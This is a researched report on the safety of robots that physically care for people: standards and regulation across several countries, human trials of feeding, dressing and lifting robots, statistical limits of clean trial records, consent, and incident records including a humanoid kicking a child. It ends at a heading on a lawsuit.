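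The 2024 draft broadens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in homes and workplaces. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that ride in lifts, and it covers wearable robots in much more detail. ISO also removed the clauses on person carriers and now states in the scope that the draft has no requirements for transporting people. The foreword doesn't explain why, but ISO may have considered the category mainly relevant to ride-on vehicles, some of which now have their own standards.

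This leaves a gap for lifting robots where the danger is greatest. The standard would presumably still cover sliding someone up the bed, but carrying them across the room to a wheelchair looks like transporting a person, for which the draft has no requirements. A maker could still follow the general clauses on stability, stopping and contact, but would have to devise the other requirements itself.

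The draft applies to robots with several uses if at least one use falls within its scope. A humanoid that carried trays and lifted patients would therefore have to meet ISO 13482 for carrying trays and medical standards for lifting patients.

### Standards for rehabilitation robots, hoists and humanoids

Medical electrical equipment must meet IEC 60601-1, a basic safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 80601-2-78 adds requirements for robots that physically interact with patients to rehabilitate, assess or compensate for impaired movement. Because these robots are meant to move impaired limbs, the standard suits personal care better than a factory robot standard does. But a therapist usually fits the device to the patient, so the robot doesn't have to find the limb itself.

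ISO 10535 covers hoists that transfer people, including their strength, stability and durability. A tester could apply the same approach to Airec by hanging 50 kg from its arms thousands of times, which would show whether the motors last but not whether the hands end up under a person's thighs. IEC 60601-2-52, the standard for medical beds, limits gaps that can trap a head or limb, and a robot arm resting beside a bed rail can create new ones.

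A walking humanoid falls over when someone cuts its power, a problem that none of these standards had to solve. ISO is working on ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively balance, but it will not cover care in a bedroom. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a separate project still at the working-draft stage in April 2026, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots. Its scope takes into account that service robots may meet people of any age or ability.

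Research on humanoids does not fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards, cybersecurity or ethics. It also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

In 2025 the IEC published IEC 63310, an international standard for eldercare robots. It covers how well a robot in a connected home performs its functions for older people. It can help buyers compare products, but it does not replace a safety standard, because a robot could perform its functions well and still press too hard on someone.

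### The law in the European Union

On 20 January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation, whose essential safety requirements machines must meet, replaces a directive from 2006. A maker who follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose can presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. ISO wrote the revision of ISO 13482 with this presumption in mind, and one annex links the standard's clauses to the regulation.

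Most makers of machines may check their own products, but an outside body must be involved when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. That could include a vision system that stops a robot before it hits someone. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a network that is trained and then frozen before sale, as a cautious company would do. The regulation also requires makers to address the psychological stress that close interaction with a machine can cause, which matters for someone who wakes up to a robot leaning over the bed.

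If the robot is a medical device, the Medical Device Regulation applies, along with any machinery requirements that are more specific. The regulation sorts devices into four risk classes and requires a clinical evaluation for every device. Powered hoists usually fall into the lowest class, where the maker signs its own declaration. A rehabilitation robot that moves a patient's arm as therapy usually falls into the next class up, and an outside body must assess it.

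The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, such as keeping records, allowing human oversight and testing accuracy. AI in a product counts as high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A lifting robot that qualified as a lowest-class medical device would need no outside assessment, so it would avoid high-risk status by this route. If the same robot were sold as a machine with self-evolving safety software, it would need an outside assessment and count as high-risk.

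The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that represent the people and settings the system is for. A company could hardly claim to meet this requirement if it trained and tested a care robot's perception mostly on images of standing adults.

Under the original AI Act, the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were to begin on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in 2026 lawmakers negotiated over the date and how far the Act should apply to machinery. A company planning a launch needs to check the amended text, because the 2024 version may be out of date on both points.

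### The law in the United States, Japan and China

In the US, the FDA puts powered patient lifts, which it describes as having straps and slings, in class II, the middle of three classes. These lifts usually do not need FDA clearance before sale. A humanoid that cradles someone in its arms probably would not get this exemption, which does not cover devices that work on a fundamentally different principle. Its maker would more likely need the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and would have to present evidence of safety and effectiveness. The FDA also lets makers of AI-enabled devices agree certain software updates with it in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. This matters for a robot with a learned policy, because retraining can change how it touches people even if the hardware stays the same.

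A robot with no medical purpose does not need FDA authorisation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates such robots in homes, but it does not approve products before sale. Intertek lists UL 3300 among the North American requirements for service robots.

In Japan, medical devices need approval or certification under the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, but much care equipment is sold as welfare equipment. For these products, certification under ISO 13482 or its Japanese version, JIS B 8445, is voluntary. Panasonic (2016) announced the first certificate under the Japanese standards, for the hospital delivery robot HOSPI. The certification body JQA (2025) has been working to bring JIS B 8445 into the JIS quality mark scheme.

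Public funding can affect the choice of robot as much as the law does. When Panasonic began renting out its transfer bed in 2017, it told families that cover under long-term care insurance varied by municipality. A care home may therefore choose between two machines based on which one the insurance covers, even if only one has a safety certificate.

China's medical regulator sorts devices into three classes. Manufacturers notify the authorities about products in the lowest class and must register the others. Outside medicine, the national standard GB/T 36530 is a Chinese version of ISO 13482, and the "T" means it is recommended. China also led the work on the IEC standard for eldercare robots, and its industry ministry set up a committee on humanoid standards in 2025. A Chinese company could therefore meet a detailed performance standard for an eldercare robot while the safety standard remained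 voluntary.

### What a certificate covered: Panasonic's bed

Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed certified under ISO 13482, has a section that detaches to become a wheelchair. The carer slides the person sideways onto this section, separates it using a handheld control and raises the backrest. According to Panasonic's *Lightening the Load for Caregivers in Japan* (2020), the company chose this design because lifting machines could drop people, needed a lot of space and were hard to manoeuvre.

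JQA certified the first Resyone in February 2014, days after ISO published the standard. Under the Japanese certification scheme, as described in the Cabinet Office slides, assessors examine how the company manages its design work, whether its risk assessment is sound and whether the design deals with the hazards on the list. They then check quality control at the factory and test the product, and they continue checking after issuing the certificate.

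Panasonic's announcements do not list the individual tests done on the bed. The Japan Automobile Research Institute, which runs a robot safety test centre, offers tests of strength, stability, durability, obstacle detection and electromagnetic interference. It also measures collisions and pinching, and its equipment includes a car-crash dummy. Several of these tests would suit a bed that splits in two, because its obvious dangers are a trapped hand, a tipping wheelchair and a part that moves at the wrong moment.

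Even this simple machine was hard to certify. Kume, Tsukada and Kawakami (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of Rise Assisting Bed "Resyone®" based on ISO 13482*, describe the standard as conceptual, with no concrete values, and its requirements for safety controls as difficult to interpret. For a forerunner of the bed, Kume and colleagues had built a prototype safety control system without software, because developing safety software to the required standard took so much work. 久米, 塚田 and 河上 (2018), in *離床アシストロボット"リショーネPlus"の安全技術開発*, explain that the safety controls for the later model, Resyone Plus, had to be affordable in small production runs because care robots sell in small numbers and buyers want them cheap.

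Some safety concerns remained after the bed was certified. In a 2014 report on its use in 37 care facilities, Panasonic's engineers quoted a worker who feared that someone with poor posture might fall from the wheelchair because the armrests were low. Panasonic's *離床アシストロボット「リショーネPlus」がISO13482に基づく認証を取得* (2017) announced larger, covered armrests on the new model. The company had also adjusted the timing of the backrest and leg rest so that people slid less and felt less squeezed while sitting up. JQA reassessed the modified bed before issuing a new certificate.

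That history is a good argument for certification, which made a company work through the hazards and have an outsider check the result. But Resyone's motors only move parts of the bed along fixed paths, so it never has to locate a person. Its certificate gives no reason to trust a robot that does the carer's work.

### How well the rules fit a learned robot

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on nearly every mechanical danger of a care robot.

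| Danger | Where the draft deals with it |
|---|---|
| Pressing too hard | Physical contact with people (4.10.7) and force control (6.8) |
| Failing to stop, or stopping badly | Power failure (4.2.4), stopping and braking (6.2), and moving the robot in an emergency (6.10) |
| Tipping over | Stability when travelling, carrying loads or colliding (4.10.2 to 4.10.5) and stability control (6.7) |
| Not detecting a person or object | Object sensing (6.6.2) |
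| Making a wrong decision | Autonomous decisions and actions (4.12) |
| Bending a joint too far | Range of motion (5.11), for wearable robots only |

The requirements on stability and stopping fit care robots best. The clause on moving a robot in an emergency would apply to one that has trapped someone's arm against a bed rail. The requirements on force fit less well, because ISO defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk and lets the manufacturer decide which contacts to allow. The clause on bending joints too far should apply to any robot that moves a limb, since a washing robot can push an elbow past its range even though nobody wears it.

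The draft has no clause specifically about learned vision systems or policies. The closest is a clause of about a page on autonomous decisions, which includes a subclause on testing. None of the draft's 43 required references is on machine learning. One is on sensors that protect people and helps in judging a camera or a scanner, but it doesn't cover a VLA, which may never produce a separate estimate of where the arm is.

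The reliability levels also concern faults, such as a broken wire or an error in the safety software, rather than perception. A camera system with no faults can still estimate that a forearm is 3 cm farther away than it is because the blanket is thick. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise when nothing has broken. Care robots need a similar standard, with test cases that include blankets, tubes and people who curl up.

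Testing alone is unlikely to show that a learned system is as reliable as level d requires. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of operation without such an error. The fleet of 500 washing robots would need four years to accumulate those hours, and if its developers retrained the model during that time, they would have to start again.

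Standards writers have reasons to keep the standards general. ISO 13482 has to cover delivery robots, powered suits and beds, and ISO notes in the draft that the same hazard can carry different risks on different robots. A fixed list of tests for learned systems might soon be out of date, and test cases for one robot could be useless for another. In 2024 ISO and the IEC published a technical report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements.

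These reasons justify leaving out a list of approved algorithms, but not leaving perception to the maker's judgement. A standard could require every maker to report worst-case position errors for each group of users without prescribing a perception method. The critics are right that a procedure without values is hard to use, especially for a small company with no experience of certification.

For now, a developer can keep the learned policy out of the safety case for some tasks. For washing, the safety case can rest on a separate force limiter, which a certifier can test with existing methods. This does not work for lifting, because if the policy puts one of the robot's arms under the person's waist instead of the thighs, the limiter may not detect a problem until the person starts to slide.

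## Trials with people before and during deployment

A certifier can test a force limiter with instruments, but those tests don't measure flinching, fatigue or fear. Only trials with people can do that, so researchers usually start with people who can protect themselves and work towards those who cannot.

### The usual order

Trials begin with staff and healthy volunteers, because they can feel pain, report it and pull away. People with disabilities take part next, with a researcher or therapist beside them. The robot goes into care homes, hospitals or private homes only after both stages.

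| Stage | What researchers measure | Who can stop the robot | What ends a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and healthy volunteers | Forces, how much of the task the robot finishes, comfort ratings | The volunteer, an experimenter, an automatic force limit | Completion, too much force, no progress, a request to stop |
| People with disabilities, supervised | The same, plus how often researchers step in and how the robot copes with spasms and unusual postures | The same, plus a therapist or carer; the person needs a button they can reach | The same, plus fatigue, pain or a spasm |
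| Care homes, hospitals, private homes | Adverse events, breakdowns, ease of use, staff time, the person's independence | The person, a carer nearby, sometimes remote support staff | The end of the agreed period, an injury, or the person withdrawing |

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes most of this progression for one robot. The team tested the robot with able-bodied students, then with eight people whose impairments made it hard to eat with ordinary cutlery. One man, Henry, also used it in his home in California. He ran more than 130 feedings in morning, evening and night-time lighting to find out whether he could manage without a carer or researcher.

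The first stage, testing with healthy participants, can easily miss harm. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which hold a patient and move their legs to practise walking. Eighteen reported at least one adverse event, meaning an injury or other unwanted medical event during the trial, but none of the studies with healthy participants did. Many care robots, including E2-CARE from Wu and colleagues, have not got past this stage.

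### Feeding

Feeding robots have gone furthest in trials with people. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe an arm that mounts on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user picks a bite on a phone or tablet, and the arm spears it and brings it to their mouth. The software stops a movement if the sensor on the fork measures a force of more than 1 N on the way to the face, or more than 4 N in most other movements. Each user also has an emergency button within reach.

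Five people with motor impairments and a paralysed adviser to the project ate a meal with a feeding robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%). It stopped where the person could eat the bite 94% of the time for the first participant and every time for the others. Researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move a plate, straighten the fork or restart software. Four of the five participants, and the adviser, felt confident that they would remain safe.

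The adviser then used the robot at home for five days and ten meals, which exposed problems that the cafeteria trial had not. In the cafeteria, every bite had reached him. At home, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites by itself at only six of the ten meals. Windows, lamps and shiny surfaces interfered with the face detector, and at one meal a carer put a cap on his head because the detector was registering light reflected off his forehead as a face. When nothing else worked, he switched the detector off and steered the fork himself.

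Another feeding robot, FEAST, spent five days in homes with two community researchers, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026). The largest recent trial tested a commercial product, the Obi3. In *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, Osal and colleagues, 2026), people used it for at least five meals in a week, at home, at school or wherever they normally ate. Fifty people enrolled and 42 completed the follow-up survey. Of those 42, 15 could not feed themselves unaided and the other 27 were carers and clinicians. On a scale the manufacturer devised, the average feeding impairment of the 15 fell from 3.8 to 0.6. There were no adverse events or malfunctions.

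The result is encouraging, but the manufacturer ran the trial, and Nanavati and colleagues list the Obi as having no face detection. The trial is therefore evidence for a robot that moves a spoon to a preset place, but not for one that has to find the mouth.

### Dressing and bathing

Dressing trials have reached healthy volunteers. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, had a robot pull sleeves onto 12 people aged 21 to 39 while they waved, rubbed their noses or used a phone. The movements stood in for tremors, spasticity and shifts in posture. Each trial ended when one of five things happened:

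- the sleeve covered the shoulder
- the robot had taken 80 steps, each about a second long
- it had made no progress for more than ten steps
- the participant asked to stop
- the force passed 18 N

Over 168 trials, the team's own method covered 85% of the arm on average. When people lowered their arm, coverage fell to 60%. The sleeve hid the arm from the camera, and some volunteers pulled hard against the cloth. In one failure, the robot had the arm in view at the start but lost track of where it bent, and the garment caught beneath the elbow. Average coverage also does not show how many trials ended because of force, which is the first figure anyone judging safety would want.

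Teams set different force limits. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that pauses above 35 N and prompts the user to free the garment. In one trial, it paused within five milliseconds of the force crossing that limit, the user fixed the snag in about three seconds, and the force dropped to 1.8 N. But the software had flagged a possible snag at 15 N, more than seven seconds before the robot paused. Hao and colleagues' limit would have stopped the robot earlier. The method also depends on the user having a free hand and understanding the prompt.

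The evidence on bathing is thinner. Madan and colleagues tested RABBIT with 12 participants, who each went through nine washing, rinsing or drying trials and one complete wash, and rated the complete wash 4.83 out of 5 for comfort on average. *SkinGrip* (2024) tested a soft gripper that wipes a whole arm or leg. Twelve able-bodied adults, 27 years old on average, lay on a hospital bed while the robot wiped rings of shaving cream off their limbs. The shaving cream made coverage easy to see, but tests on healthy skin can't show whether the wiping would be too rough for other people. For showering, *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities* is at an earlier stage, studying what the intended users would want from a robotic showerhead.

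### Walking with a humanoid

Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) studied older people touching a robot at a hospital in Heidelberg. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, 24 people aged 68 to 88, 21 of them women, each walked a ten-metre path and back in four different ways beside TIAGo Pro, a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot held out its arm and waited for the person to take it. The team estimated the force from the torques in the robot's joints.

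| How they walked | Median force | Felt safe (out of 5) | Trusted the robot (out of 5) | Overall rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 1.2 N | 4.83 | 4.29 | 8.62 |
| Holding the robot's wrist | 9.0 N | 4.96 | 4.75 | 8.46 |
| Linking arms | 5.9 N | 4.50 | 4.17 | 7.42 |
| Resting a forearm on the robot's | 14.3 N | 4.96 | 4.46 | 8.92 |

The 1.2 N reading with nobody touching the robot roughly indicates the measurement error. Forces peaked at about 20 N, below the discounted 35 N limit for the arm. Heart rate rose only from 78 to 79 beats a minute, and one measure of sweating rose slightly when people linked arms or rested a forearm. People disliked linking arms, which felt rigid and forced them to walk close to the robot.

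Leven and colleagues conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to guidance without contact, but the overall ratings support this only weakly. Walking without contact scored higher than holding the wrist, and the three highest-rated options scored within half a point of one another.

The participants were also fit. They had to be free of frailty and cognitive impairment and able to walk 20 metres unaided four times. Their usual pace was 1.16 m/s, more than twice the robot's top speed in the trial. They used the robot for company rather than support. The trial did not test what happens when someone who needs the arm for support stumbles and puts most of their weight on it, which could mean several hundred newtons for a 60 kg person.

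### How Japan tests care robots

Japan tests care robots both in a laboratory and in the places where people live. Its robot safety test centre in Tsukuba opened in 2010, and makers can use the results of its bench tests when they apply for certification. The health ministry also supports "living labs", where developers can try equipment in mock care rooms before taking it to a care home.

Field trials then test whether the equipment helps. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* studied how far nursing-home residents moved around and how their facial expressions changed. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* tracked a carer's gaze during a transfer with Panasonic's Resyone bed and sorted what the carer looked at into categories such as the resident's face, the resident's legs and the remote control. Measures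 like these suit a machine that a carer operates.

Trials can also be too short to judge a robot fairly. In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, carers who used robots for one day had less pain during transfers, feeding and toileting, but all three tasks took longer, partly because the equipment was new to them. Care homes notice such delays. *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* reports that the homes Vogt and König visited in 2019 were introducing robotic devices only reluctantly.

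Robots seem to improve staffing in the care homes that adopt them. Stanford (2026) describes work by economists who used regional differences in subsidies to estimate that robots raised the number of care workers employed by 28%. This supports buying the equipment now on sale, most of which either leaves handling residents to a carer or involves no handling.

### What recent pilots let robots do

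Most pilots in 2025 and 2026 keep the robot's hands off people:

- In a Tokyo care facility, a doll-sized robot sings pop songs and leads stretches, according to The Star's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025).
- In other Tokyo homes, staff hand residents baby-sized plush robots, as Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) reports.
- Since July 2026, a 170 cm walking humanoid called cinnamon 1 has been on trial in a Japanese nursing home. The company's press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), describes patrols, with answering nurse calls to come.
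- For the Charité hospital in Berlin, engineers are adapting a robot to restock gloves and dressings, read stories aloud and measure heart rate without contact, according to Müller, in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*.

The New Hampshire pilot of Stretch 4 follows the same pattern. No robot in the five trials washes, dresses, turns or lifts anyone. Only the plush robots are designed for contact, and the resident holds the robot.

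Caution is one reason, and staff attitudes may be another. Social Europe's *Robots in social care*, written from a care workers' union, cites a survey in which 3,800 care workers in Finland accepted robots least for tasks that involve touch. The hours a robot spends patrolling corridors are not evidence that it can wash or lift people safely.

A robot that isn't meant to touch people can still bump into them. In *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, staff in three units rated collisions with a small robot. The median rating was 1 in the dementia and general units and 3 in the short-stay unit. Nobody reported an adverse event.

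### What a clean record proves

The 3/n rule, which limits what a monitor with no misses can prove, applies to lifts too. If each lift fails with probability p, the chance of n lifts in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still believable, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for large n is

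p ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. The table applies it to 40 lifts a day, the number RIKEN's researchers counted for one carer's five residents.

| Lifts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | What that would mean at 40 lifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Nine failures a day |
| 140 | 2.1% | A failure nearly every day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | One every eight days |
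| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every eight months |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 lifts without a failure, or two years of work at 40 a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. Lifting robots are far from that number. QOSHE's *Even in Japan, robots are a long way from being fully‑fledged carers* (2026) describes a Tokyo laboratory where engineers had repeated a mannequin lift hundreds of times with mixed results.

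The same arithmetic weakens the Obi3 result. Fifteen people each ate at least five meals, for a total of at least 75, so the trial is compatible with adverse events at up to 4% of meals.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but trials on the same person are not independent. Hao and colleagues ran 264 dressing trials on only 12 people. If the robot consistently fails with a certain kind of elbow, 22 trials on someone with a different kind will not reveal it. Even if every trial with the 12 people had succeeded, the robot could still have a problem that affects one person in five.

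Nobody certifies a hoist by lifting 30,000 patients, and bench tests are also enough for a care robot's motors and force limiters. But the robot's choice of where to put its arms depends on the person, so it needs trials with many different people. Researchers can learn more from each trial by recording how close it came to a limit. A hundred lifts that all stayed below half the permitted force are better evidence than a hundred lifts recorded only as successful.

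### Who was in control

In many trials, a person does part of the robot's job. In the Heidelberg study, an experimenter walked about two metres behind and drove the robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis watched a robot fetch kitchen items and chose how fast it should move and how close it should come. The study deliberately left out feeding and handing over objects. A human operator secretly controlled the arm, a technique called Wizard of Oz. This is a good way to learn what people want, but it provides no evidence that the robot could do the task alone.

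A supervisor with a stop button has a subtler effect. If the supervisor prevents a share c of the failures and nobody records those rescues, a clean record of n lifts supports only

failure rate without the supervisor ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − c))

If a supervisor catches nine in ten failures, 30,000 lifts without an uncaught failure show only that the robot alone would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 lifts. At 40 lifts a day, it could still fail about once every 25 days. The remedy is to log every intervention and count it as a failure if it prevented harm, and also to publish the total, as Nanavati and colleagues did.

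Supervision during a trial also has to match supervision in deployment. Three researchers attended each meal in the cafeteria and offices, one to keep the participant company, one to take notes and one to monitor the software. A care home at night may have one carer for a whole corridor.

If a company plans to sell the robot with a remote operator, it should run the trial with that operator and include slow connections and operators who look after several robots at once. A hand moving at 0.07 m/s travels 3.5 cm during a half-second delay. Against an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, that adds 35 N of force, which is the whole discounted limit for an arm.

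### Consent

Trials mostly leave out people who cannot consent. Fairman and colleagues excluded anyone unable to give informed consent, and Leven and colleagues required a score of at least 25 out of 30 on a common test of memory and thinking. Both decisions protect people, but they also mean that the results do not cover many nursing-home residents, since dementia is one of the main reasons people move into a home.

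A person with mild dementia may still be able to decide about a particular trial if someone explains it simply. If not, a legal representative can give permission, but the research should generally be likely to benefit the group that person belongs to and impossible to do with others instead. The person's own agreement still matters, and researchers need to ask again each session because someone who was willing before may now be frightened.

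A resident may refuse without words, so before the trial starts the team should write down which signs end it, such as pushing the robot away, stiffening or calling out. Someone who knows the resident should hold the stop button, because some people with dementia also resist washing by a human carer, and a stranger may misread the reason. Trials in which a hidden person operates the robot are a particular problem, because researchers normally explain the deception afterwards and a person with dementia may not remember the explanation.

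Children can take part in some trials. Fairman and colleagues accepted them from the age of five if a parent consented and the child agreed, and the younger ones answered questions with emoji. An infant can neither agree nor refuse, so parents decide, within limits set by an ethics committee. Committees generally accept more than a small risk to a child only when the child stands to benefit. A healthy newborn gains nothing from being lifted by a robot instead of a parent, so a committee seems unlikely to approve such a trial. If one did, a nurse would have to hold the stop button, and because the baby could not ask to stop, the trial would have to end when heart rate, breathing or crying passed a set limit.

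### After a software update

After their first participant, Nanavati and colleagues changed the software and made the robot 66% faster. Such changes are ordinary and useful in developing a research prototype, but for a safety claim, the first participant tested a different robot. In ISO's spring model, the peak force of an impact rises in proportion to speed, so a robot hand moving 66% faster would hit a person with 66% more peak force unless something else limited it.

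Changes that look smaller can matter as much. Hao and colleagues trained three versions of their dressing policy that differed only in how software had labelled the training images. In trials with three volunteers, the versions covered 77%, 84% and 87% of the arm. The feeding robot's camera also shifted slightly when a screw hole in its housing broke during the move to the adviser's home. A tilt of 0.05 radians, about three degrees, was enough to put the fork 5 mm off centre and make food roll away.

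How much evidence an update voids depends on what it changes. New wording on the screen leaves the force tests valid, although staff may need to try the screen again. A new vision model voids the position errors measured with the old one, but the bench results for a separate force limiter remain valid if nobody has altered it. A retrained policy voids the record of clean lifts, because the old policy performed them all.

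Frequent updates leave little time to test each version. At 40 lifts a day, a robot completes 1,200 lifts in a month, which can at best show a failure rate below 0.25%, or one failure every ten days. A company that retrains monthly would need 25 robots to collect 30,000 lifts before the next version replaced the one being tested. Releasing less often would require fewer robots. Between releases, the company can test a new version on recorded sensor data, then in simulation and on mannequins, and then with healthy volunteers before using it on anyone who cannot pull away.

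## Incidents, near misses and what they show

Once a care robot is in daily use, accident reports become the main evidence of how it fails. They can cover far more hours of use than any trial, but people do not file them to answer research questions, and each collection is incomplete.

### Where people record accidents

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE. Japan divides the work among several bodies. AI incident databases mostly collect news stories.

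| Collection | Who reports | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE (US) | Manufacturers, hospitals, nursing homes, some patients | Robots that are not medical devices, accidents that staff prevented, how often people use each device |
| Accident reports to municipalities (Japan) | Care providers | Technical detail about the machine |
| Serious product accidents (Japan, since 2007) | Makers and importers of consumer products | Skin tears, bruises and other injuries that heal within 30 days |
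| Near-miss examples from the Association for Technical Aids (Japan) | Carers and equipment advisers | Frequency, because it is a set of examples for teaching |
| AI Incident Database (since 2020) and the OECD's monitor | Journalists, indirectly | Anything that happens in a bedroom and stays out of the news |

Incident reports strongly overrepresent the worst outcomes, as those on bed rails show. Between 1985 and the start of 2009, the FDA received 803 reports of people caught, trapped or strangled in beds with rails. Of these people, 480 died, 138 were injured, and 185 escaped injury because staff stepped in. The reports contain more than two deaths for every rescue, but staff surely free a trapped arm far more often than they find someone dead, so most near misses must never have reached the FDA.

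News-based databases can also overcount incidents, because their entries partly reflect news coverage and can include harm that has not happened. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* classes a former engineer's allegations about the company's robots as an "AI Incident", although the harm has not yet occurred, according to the entry's own AI-written explanation.

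A nurse who fills in an accident form can describe the bruise, but not the software's estimate of where the patient's arm was. Only the robot's log can show that, and manufacturers rarely publish logs. Even with a complete set of accident reports, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the robot misjudged a distance or its controller pushed too hard.

### Injuries from machines that already handle people

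Patient hoists are the closest existing machines to a lifting robot. The FDA warns that falls from these hoists have caused head injuries, broken bones and deaths, but gives no total. Typically, a carer picks a sling of the wrong size, a loop slips off its hook, or the hoist tips over because its legs are too close together. The hoist does not sense any of these problems. A robot doing the same job would have to notice a badly placed sling or arm, which trained carers sometimes misjudge.

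Minor harm is better documented for stationary gait robots, or gait trainers, because researchers looked for it. The review that found no adverse events in studies of healthy volunteers covered 985 participants in all. Across all its studies, it found at least 169 device-related adverse events in 79 to 124 people, roughly one participant in ten. The range is wide because many studies did not report how many people were affected. Skin and soft-tissue injuries were the most common, caused by pressure and rubbing under cuffs and harnesses. Muscle and joint injuries came next, and the reviewers attributed them largely to robot joints that were misaligned with the patient's.

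The spring calculation for a misplaced forearm applies here too. If a cuff and its frame have a combined stiffness of 1,000 N/m and the robot's knee sits 2 cm from the patient's, the cuff can push on the leg with up to 20 N at each step, perhaps a thousand times in a session. A therapist had strapped the leg in, so the force came from an error in position, not in recognition.

Powered exoskeletons, which people wear to stand and walk, add the danger of a fall. When the FDA authorised the first one for people with spinal cord injuries, in 2014, it listed falls, pressure sores and changes in blood pressure among the risks. Bones can also break without an obvious accident. In 2019 Dutch clinicians described two people with spinal cord injuries who each broke a bone while using an exoskeleton. Leg bones become thinner after a spinal cord injury, so they can break under a force that a healthy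 leg would withstand, perhaps without the wearer noticing.

Surgical robots have the fullest incident record of any robot that touches patients. From 2000 to 2013 the FDA received 10,624 reports about them, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Using an estimate of the number of operations, researchers calculated a rate of about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations. That rate does not apply to care robots, because a surgeon controls a surgical robot throughout the operation. Nobody publishes a comparable count of the washes or lifts that care robots perform, so the same calculation can't be done for them.

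Hospital delivery robots hardly appear in medical incident records. They carry linen and medicines and are not usually medical devices, so if one bumps a patient's ankle, the hospital may record it only in its own log, or not at all. There appears to be no published total of the injuries they cause.

A better-documented case involved a similar machine, a security robot weighing about 136 kg, at a shopping centre in California in July 2016. The parents of a 16-month-old boy said it knocked him down and ran over his foot. Its maker, Knightscope, said that the robot had veered to avoid him and that he had run backwards into it. The company's account implies that the robot recognised an obstacle and chose a path that still ended in contact, while under the parents' account it may not have detected him at all. No independent party published the sensor data, which could have shown which account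 was right.

### The kick in Xinjiang

In early June 2026 a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, kicked a boy in the stomach while performing martial arts for a crowd in Xinjiang. The robot, wearing a clown wig, did a spin kick, and the child doubled over and fell (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). He was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were "slow to react" (Shanghai Daily, cited in Zwiezen, 2026, *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*).

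The robot weighs about 32 kg, and Prada quotes a joint torque of more than 100 N·m. At the end of a 60 cm leg, 100 N·m produces a push of about 170 N, which is more than ISO allows on a factory worker's abdomen, even without accounting for the speed of the kick.

No published account establishes whether the robot was sensing people, though the G1 has a depth camera and a laser scanner that would allow it. Routines like this usually come from a recording of a human performer. Engineers train a policy in simulation to reproduce the recorded movement while keeping the robot balanced. The policy receives joint angles, the tilt of the body and the current point in the routine, but no camera images, so it cannot respond to a child standing in the way before the foot hits him. A preset routine is the most likely explanation, but Unitree has not confirmed it in any of these accounts. According to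 Prada's subheading, engineers described the robot as working "as intended", but the article names no engineer and includes no such statement. The robot backed away after the kick, but an operator or the next step of the routine could equally have caused that.

The remedy depends on whether the robot was trying to detect people. If it was not, a better distance estimate would not have helped, and the staff should have kept the audience further back than the robot could reach. If it was, and it overestimated the boy's distance by half a metre, the same error could happen at a bedside. In *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, Nisevic and Ge (2026) also leave open whether the robot had adequate perception and properly set limits, and whether anyone was meaningfully in control. The robot's log would settle the matter quickly by showing whether a person detector was running and whether its output could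 alter the movement.

Footage of a robot headbutting a woman had gone viral before the video of the kick. ScienceAlert discusses that earlier footage and suggests restricting the use of robots in confined spaces full of people, which would have protected the boy regardless of what the robot was sensing.

### Gruendel against Figure AI

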